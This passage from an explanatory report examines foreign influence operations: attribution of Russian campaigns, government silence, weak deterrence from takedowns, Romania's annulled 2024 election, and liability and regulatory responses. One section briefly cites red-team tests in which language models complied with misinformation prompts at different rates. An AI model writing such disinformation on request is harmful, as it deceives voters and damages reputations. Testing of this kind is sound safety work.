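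A different Russia-aligned operation had already targeted some of the same contests. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that in September Graphika attributed a series of apparently AI-made videos about Democratic Senate candidates to Operation Overload. Some of the videos imitated CNN, the BBC and other large news organisations. Both operations attacked Democrats in Ohio, Maine and Texas with fake news reports or testimony, so an analyst could not have told them apart by their targets alone.

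According to NV, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Kremlin had authorised a new online influence campaign. NV does not say that the assessments covered Storm-1516, and it published its report before the October videos appeared, so the assessments can't establish who ordered those videos.

Linking a new video to Storm-1516 and linking Storm-1516 to the GRU are separate judgements, and each adds uncertainty. If an analyst were 90% sure of the first and, given that, 80% sure that the GRU had paid for the work, the probability that the GRU had paid for the video would be

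0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026) judged that the CopyCop network "very likely" targeted an AI data centre in Armenia in June and July, using fake news reports that invented an earthquake risk, among other things. That judgement is about which network was responsible, not who paid for the campaign.

The midterm videos would have helped Republican candidates if voters had believed them. But YAC News, which is strongly critical of the Republicans, reports that there is no published evidence of contact between Storm-1516 and the Trump campaign or any Republican organisation.

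## Naming the culprit in public, and who answers when none is found

Suppose an informant at a public relations firm tells the government that a neighbouring country paid for the milk story. The government may still decide not to accuse anyone, even though it now knows the sponsor. If it publishes details that only five people at the firm knew, the firm will probably work out who talked, but without those details the public has to take the government's word.

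### Why governments stay silent

An accusation can also spread the story. If 5,000 people have read about the infected milk and 2% believe it, the campaign has 100 believers. If a minister then denounces the story on television to two million viewers, and even one in a thousand believes it, the story gains 2,000 more. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review of ways to disrupt foreign influence operations, argues that the pro-Chinese Spamouflage network and Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that cloned Western news sites, got far more attention from politicians and the press than their small audiences justified.

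Domestic politics can matter more than either risk. By July 2016 the FBI was investigating Russian interference, but apart from an October statement about hacked emails, the Obama administration held back its public response until after the November election. It imposed sanctions on 29 December and published the intelligence agencies' findings on 6 January 2017. A bipartisan Senate committee later concluded that officials had feared appearing to help one candidate, damaging confidence in the vote and provoking Russia further. Holding back also drew criticism from Donald Trump, who later blamed Obama for failing to act.

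German officials also kept quiet in 2021, when doctored nude images and false stories linked to Russian state media targeted Annalena Baerbock, the only woman running for chancellor. Many Germans were making sexist attacks on her too, so blaming Russia might have inflamed the argument, and Germany was still trying to preserve its energy ties with Moscow. In May 2024, two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Germany recalled its ambassador to Russia. Baerbock, by then foreign minister, publicly accused Russian military hackers of interfering in German politics.

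A government can instead leave the accusation to somebody else. During the Covid-19 pandemic, European governments let the EU's diplomatic service name Russia and China in its reports, which spared them a quarrel with their own citizens, many of whom were repeating the same claims about vaccines. Social media companies are cautious too. Pamment and Smith found that most of the companies' takedown announcements blamed proxies rather than governments.

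*Calling Out Russia* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025) reports that on 13 May 2025 President Macron announced that France would systematically name those behind hostile acts. A fixed policy makes an accusation look less like a political choice. But it also means that when France names no one, people may be more likely to conclude that it lacks evidence or is protecting a friend.

### Whether operators come back

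Governments and companies hope that exposing a campaign will lead to punishment, and that punishment will discourage the next one. Colley found limited evidence that takedowns, sanctions and prosecutions disrupt campaigns in the short term, and hardly any evidence that they deter future ones.

| Measure | Immediate effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms removed Spamouflage and Doppelgänger accounts | Both lost large numbers of accounts and sites | Both continued at scale |
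| The EU banned the Russian outlet RT in March 2022 | Visits from search engines fell by 100%, visits from social media by 70% and worldwide traffic by 18% | RT used mirror sites and other people's YouTube channels |
| Governments sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm behind Doppelgänger | The firm could no longer legally trade with companies in those countries | In 2026 it still had access to services in Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland |
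| US prosecutors charged two RT employees in 2024 over $10 million paid to Tenet Media, an American company | Tenet closed and lost a YouTube channel with 316,000 subscribers | The long-term effect is unclear |
| The US hacked Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2018 elections | The agency went offline temporarily | No evidence of lasting deterrence |

Takedowns work mainly by raising the operator's costs. A fake news site that takes $500 to build and lasts ten weeks costs $50 a week. If a platform blocks it after one week, the cost rises to $500 a week. But if AI cuts the cost of building the site to $50, the weekly cost falls back to $50, even with the block. Doppelgänger's operators may have planned for this, since many of their cloned sites were crude and unfinished.

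Sanctions also depend on companies enforcing them. The 2 December edition of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that France's media regulator had to send Meta, Telegram and X formal notices requiring them to block accounts of Russian media and public figures under EU sanctions. The platforms had ignored earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money.

Colley thinks such measures may deter individuals and private firms but probably not a well-funded state. Russia, for example, gave John Mark Dougan his medal the same month the EU sanctioned him. Deterrence is also nearly impossible to prove, because nobody can observe the campaigns a government decided not to run.

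### The annulled Romanian election

Romania responded to a suspected influence operation by cancelling an election. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had polled at a few per cent weeks earlier, won the first round of the presidential vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified five intelligence files, and on 6 December the court annulled the vote. The annulment invalidated nearly 48,000 second-round votes that Romanians abroad had already cast, according to *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*.

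*How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate* (Šlerka and Stănoiu, 2024) reported that the files described a coordinated TikTok campaign involving more than 25,000 accounts. One account had paid influencers $381,000, although Georgescu said his campaign had no funding. Intelligence officers thought a skilled marketing firm was probably involved and that a "state actor" might have directed the accounts. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*, they strongly suggested Russia was responsible but did not directly accuse it.

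Many viewers could not have recognised the campaign as political advertising for Georgescu. Popular TikTok users made videos about the kind of leader Romania needed and tagged them with shared hashtags, including one meaning "steadiness and uprightness". Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok* reports that the videos typically drew 100,000 to 500,000 views and never mentioned a candidate. Georgescu's name came up more than anyone else's in the comments.

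Critics thought the court had used weak evidence to remove an unwelcome winner. ZNetwork's *Romanians told to vote better*, an opinion article, points out that the two established parties had appointed all nine judges. It also calls the influencers' pay paltry beside the €11 million, about 29 times as much, that the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, spent on his own campaign. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because viewers can discount an advert only if they recognise it as one. Still, the small hidden payments do not show that the campaign decided the result.

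Romania's tax authority later traced the payment for a TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, an established party that had worked through a public relations firm, Kensington Communication. The payment alone doesn't prove that the party meant to promote Georgescu, though IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* treats it as proof that the party was behind his campaign. A party could pay for videos that name nobody, and other people could then fill the comments with the name of a candidate it opposes.

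In October 2026, prosecutors charged the businessman Bogdan Peșchir with 874 acts of bribing voters (Ilie, 2026, *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*). They allege that he gave away $290,225 between 13 October and 27 November 2024. According to Monitorulcj.ro's *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei lui Călin Georgescu pe TikTok, trimis în judecată* (2026), he sent 105 TikTok users 868 "gifts", which recipients can turn into cash. The gifts were worth $251,065, or about $2,400 per user. He sent the other $39,160 to two people in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say the gifts disguised payments to influencers during live sessions in which Peșchir steered the conversation.

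Case transcripts suggest that the campaign knew about Peșchir. *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Pricop, 2026) reports that he contacted a volunteer who was collecting signatures for Georgescu and offered his services. A message to him from the candidate's account said that the sender was deleting the conversation and advised him to do the same. A court has yet to decide whether any of this was a crime.

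The known payments therefore came from Romanians and don't link the influencers to Moscow. The evidence of Russian involvement concerns other activity. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that four companies with clear links to Russia had targeted Romanians during the campaign, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). He described networks of bots and trolls, and nostalgic, religious, conspiratorial and alternative-medicine messages that had circulated since 2022. Georgescu faces a separate trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others, on charges of acting against the constitutional order. Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* that the High Court allowed it to begin in August.

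Generative AI played only a small part in what investigators have documented. The money went to real people who appeared in live sessions and made videos. Florența mentioned a surge of AI-made messages that stirred up tension, but he gave no numbers, and he was speaking about 2025 as well as the election. TikTok's recommendation software, which is AI in a broader sense, probably mattered more because it selected which videos people saw.

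Romania repeated the election in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and Nicușor Dan won. Later evidence has strengthened the court's December 2024 case, but it supports the claim of hidden campaign funding more than the claim that a Russian operation changed the outcome.

### What the United States closed

In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots marked for Trump in Pennsylvania. The next day, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, blamed Russian operators for it. By the 2026 midterms, the Trump administration had closed or cut the offices that did this kind of work.

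The Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and CISA suspended staff who worked on election misinformation. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign influence, the successor to the Global Engagement Center. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, then announced plans to close the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had brought together the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence, according to the EU's security research institute (EUISS, 2025).

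The administration argued that such programmes restricted free speech. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), an October Bloomberg article, describes the task force and the centre as dismantled. The White House replied that it was protecting elections by prosecuting election crimes and making voting systems more secure, which is a different job from exposing propaganda.

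The intelligence agencies still watched foreign campaigns. People familiar with their findings told Drozdiak that Russia was trying to discredit lawmakers who supported Ukraine, China was targeting particular contests, and Iran was trying to undermine trust in the electoral system. But they spoke anonymously, and voters had no public statement to check. Television stations had to issue their own denials of Storm-1516's fake broadcasts about Senate candidates. It's hard to say how much difference an official denial would have made, since nobody has measured the effect of the one in 2024.

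### Foreign and domestic culprits

An official who looks only for foreign operators may miss the people who do most of the misleading. On 12 November 2026, the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, published *The greatest threat to European information integrity is coming from the U.S* (2026). Its headline also names the European far right as the other source. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported on an internal EU assessment of a covert Russian network that tried to exploit riots in France.

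The journalist Dave Keating makes a similar complaint about the European Commission's plan to protect democracy, which names no country except Russia. He thinks the EU depends too heavily on the United States to criticise it. EUISS notes that the US had openly supported far-right and Eurosceptic parties in Germany, Poland and Romania.

Some evidence suggests that domestic sources are larger than foreign ones. Meta said that most of the manipulation on its platforms around the European Parliament elections was domestic, though the Center for Digital Action found this hard to verify. During the pandemic, the research group EU DisinfoLab objected to the EU's focus on Russian media because most of the false claims it saw came from inside the EU. The EU's own counts don't allow a reliable comparison, because its diplomatic service deals with foreign interference and doesn't count domestic campaigns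 in the same way.

Defenders of the focus on foreign states reply that Russia and China have far more resources than a party or an influencer, and a long-term interest in weakening democracies. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Europe’s Moment of Truth* (2025) places both countries at the centre of the threat and warns that authoritarian governments increasingly work together. Citizens, unlike foreign intelligence services, also have a right to take part in their country's politics, even when they are wrong.

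This disagreement is partly about different kinds of conduct. An American vice-president who praises a European party in a speech may mislead people, but he isn't running an influence operation, because everyone knows who is speaking. A domestic party that hires fake accounts is running one, because it hides its role. In Taiwan, where the government prosecutes Chinese interference, the main parties themselves face accusations of using fake accounts and paid commenters, and the opposition accuses the government of double standards. Rules that applied to anyone who hides a sponsor would have covered Peșchir's alleged payments in Romania as well as a Russian firm's.

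### When there is nobody to sue

Courts can deal with a false accusation when the victim knows whom to sue and the harm is plain. The 18 November edition of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that, in one such case, a Spanish court ordered Alvise Pérez, a member of the European Parliament, to pay €20,000 for sharing a man's name and photograph on Telegram and linking him, without evidence, to carrying explosives.

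A claimant usually has to identify the wrongdoer, show that the wrong caused a loss, and prove how large the loss was. The dairy in the milk story would struggle with all three, because it doesn't know who wrote the story and can't separate its loss from ordinary changes in sales.

A victim who can't find the source of a false story could sue someone they can find, but the friend who forwarded it acted in good faith. In the EU, a platform is generally not liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about the post. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over what users post.

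California courts have twice relaxed the requirement to identify the wrongdoer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail fired in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both men liable unless one could prove he had not caused the injury, a rule known as alternative liability.

The rule was fair because both hunters had been careless and both were in court. The rule would help the dairy if it could prove that two firms had each published the invented story but didn't know which version the supermarkets had seen. It wouldn't help if the dairy had a list of ten suspects and nine had done nothing, because the court would be punishing nine innocent parties to reach one guilty one.

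*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and decades later Judith Sindell could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay

payment = its share of the market × the total damages

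unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. Many other American states have rejected this rule, called market-share liability.

A court might try to apply market-share liability to AI developers when nobody knows which model wrote a false story. Market share was a reasonable measure of how much harm each DES manufacturer had caused, because they all made the same drug. Language models differ in how readily they produce misinformation. In the NATO centre's tests, prompts for misinformation succeeded 5.75% of the time with one model and 71.25% with another. If those two models each had half the market and the damages were $10 million, each developer would owe $5 million, even though the prompts succeeded about 12 times as often with one model as with the other.

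| Method of dividing the damages | Developer whose model complied 5.75% of the time | Developer whose model complied 71.25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| By market share | $5 million | $5 million |
| By market share and compliance rate | $0.75 million | $9.25 million |

Under market share alone, the careful developer would pay nearly seven times as much as under the second method. But the second method assumes that operators choose models at random, when they probably prefer those that comply. It also leaves out copies of open-weight models that others have altered, for which nobody keeps sales figures. A developer might also reasonably object that, unlike a drug that causes cancer, a language model that writes a news story is not defective.

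The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, do not fill this gap. They allow individuals to claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but do not cover a damaged reputation or a company's lost sales.

### Pooling claims and paying without a culprit

Collective actions address the problem of small losses but not that of hidden authors, because they still need a defendant. Under a 2020 EU directive, approved organisations such as consumer associations can sue on behalf of many people at once, which could make it worthwhile to recover losses of $5 each. The directive covers breaches of the Digital Services Act, so an association could sue a platform for failing in its own duties without finding the author of the milk story. It would have to prove that the failure had cost its members money. The dairy could not join, because the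 directive protects consumers.

Some funds compensate victims when nobody can find the culprit. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hurt by untraced drivers, with money from motor insurers. This works because a doctor can confirm a broken leg and the circumstances usually show that a car caused it.

A similar fund for misinformation would work better for a person who lost a job over an invented scandal than for two million people who each wasted $5. If checking each claim cost $20, the fund would spend $40 million on checks to hand out $10 million. Without checks, people could claim for losses the false story didn't cause. Somebody would also have to decide which stories were false and who should pay into the fund. A levy on all AI companies would be unfair in the same way as market-share liability.

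The dairy could buy insurance instead. A policy might pay for a publicity campaign, or for lost sales above an agreed level, even if nobody identified the operator. But victims as a group would then pay for their own losses through their premiums, and the operator would lose nothing. A public accusation might even leave the dairy worse off. In 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from specialised cyber policies. If insurers treated influence operations the same way, a firm could lose its cover when a government publicly blamed a foreign state.

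Neither a fund nor insurance could repair societal harm, such as people's reluctance to believe the next genuine food warning.

### Duties that do not depend on the author

Regulators can hold known companies responsible for their own conduct without finding out who started a campaign. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess at least once a year how their services could harm elections, public debate and fundamental rights. These companies must take reasonable measures to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

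These rules apply whether Russia, a political party or a teenager wrote the milk story. A regulator could ask whether the platform made it too easy to open a thousand accounts, or whether its software kept recommending their posts. In November 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings against the design of TikTok's "For You" feed, so it was examining how the service recommends videos as well as what the videos contain.

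The results so far are modest. Colley cites experiments by the NATO centre in which platforms still failed to find and remove inauthentic content under the Act. Enforcement also depends partly on national authorities, and Spain's lacked the powers to press platforms during the general election of 29 November 2026. Fact-checkers reported that a quarter of the false claims they debunked around that election alleged electoral fraud. Fines go to public budgets, so they may prevent some harm but won't compensate the dairy.

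AI developers have similar duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the voluntary code that explains how to comply lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks. A developer could meet this duty by looking for instructions that recur across many accounts and sharing what it finds with platforms. The duty can't stop an operator who has already downloaded an open-weight model, and by itself it doesn't compensate anyone.

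During France's 2027 presidential election, the media regulator will require leading creators on YouTube and social media to follow the political balance rules that already apply to television and radio. A rule like this, aimed at well-known people, would have been useful in Romania, though it would not by itself have revealed who was paying the influencers.

These duties deal with hidden authorship better than alternative or market-share liability does, because a company pays for what it did or failed to do. But they compensate individuals poorly, so a person with serious, provable damage would still need a fund or an insurer.

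### The free speech objections

Duties to protect "public debate" from harm may also restrict it. *A shield against democracy*, by the conservative think tank MCC Brussels, argues that the EU uses the idea of foreign interference to treat dissent as an imported virus. It objects to EU funding for fact-checkers and to "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise under the Digital Services Act.

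Under the Act, trusted flaggers may report only illegal content, and the platform decides what to do about it. Users can appeal, and platforms must count harm to free expression among the risks they assess. These safeguards don't remove the incentive to delete too much, because a platform may face a large fine for leaving up a foreign campaign but only a complaint from a farmer whose post it wrongly deletes.

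The risk grows if a government with little respect for its critics controls the regulator. Colley warns that leaders could abuse such laws to suppress information that embarrasses them. Courts can also protect speech from the platforms. During Brazil's presidential run-off in October 2026, the electoral court ordered Meta not to restrict candidates' posts without good reason and banned it from recommending candidates through its algorithms.

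Regulators could avoid judging most opinions by focusing on behaviour, such as fake accounts, undisclosed payments and artificial views. A sincere voter could then say that the milk was infected, but a firm could not use a thousand fake accounts posing as voters to say it. However, if platforms had to verify every user's identity, an anonymous critic of the Chinese or Iranian government would have to trust the company never to lose the records or hand them over.
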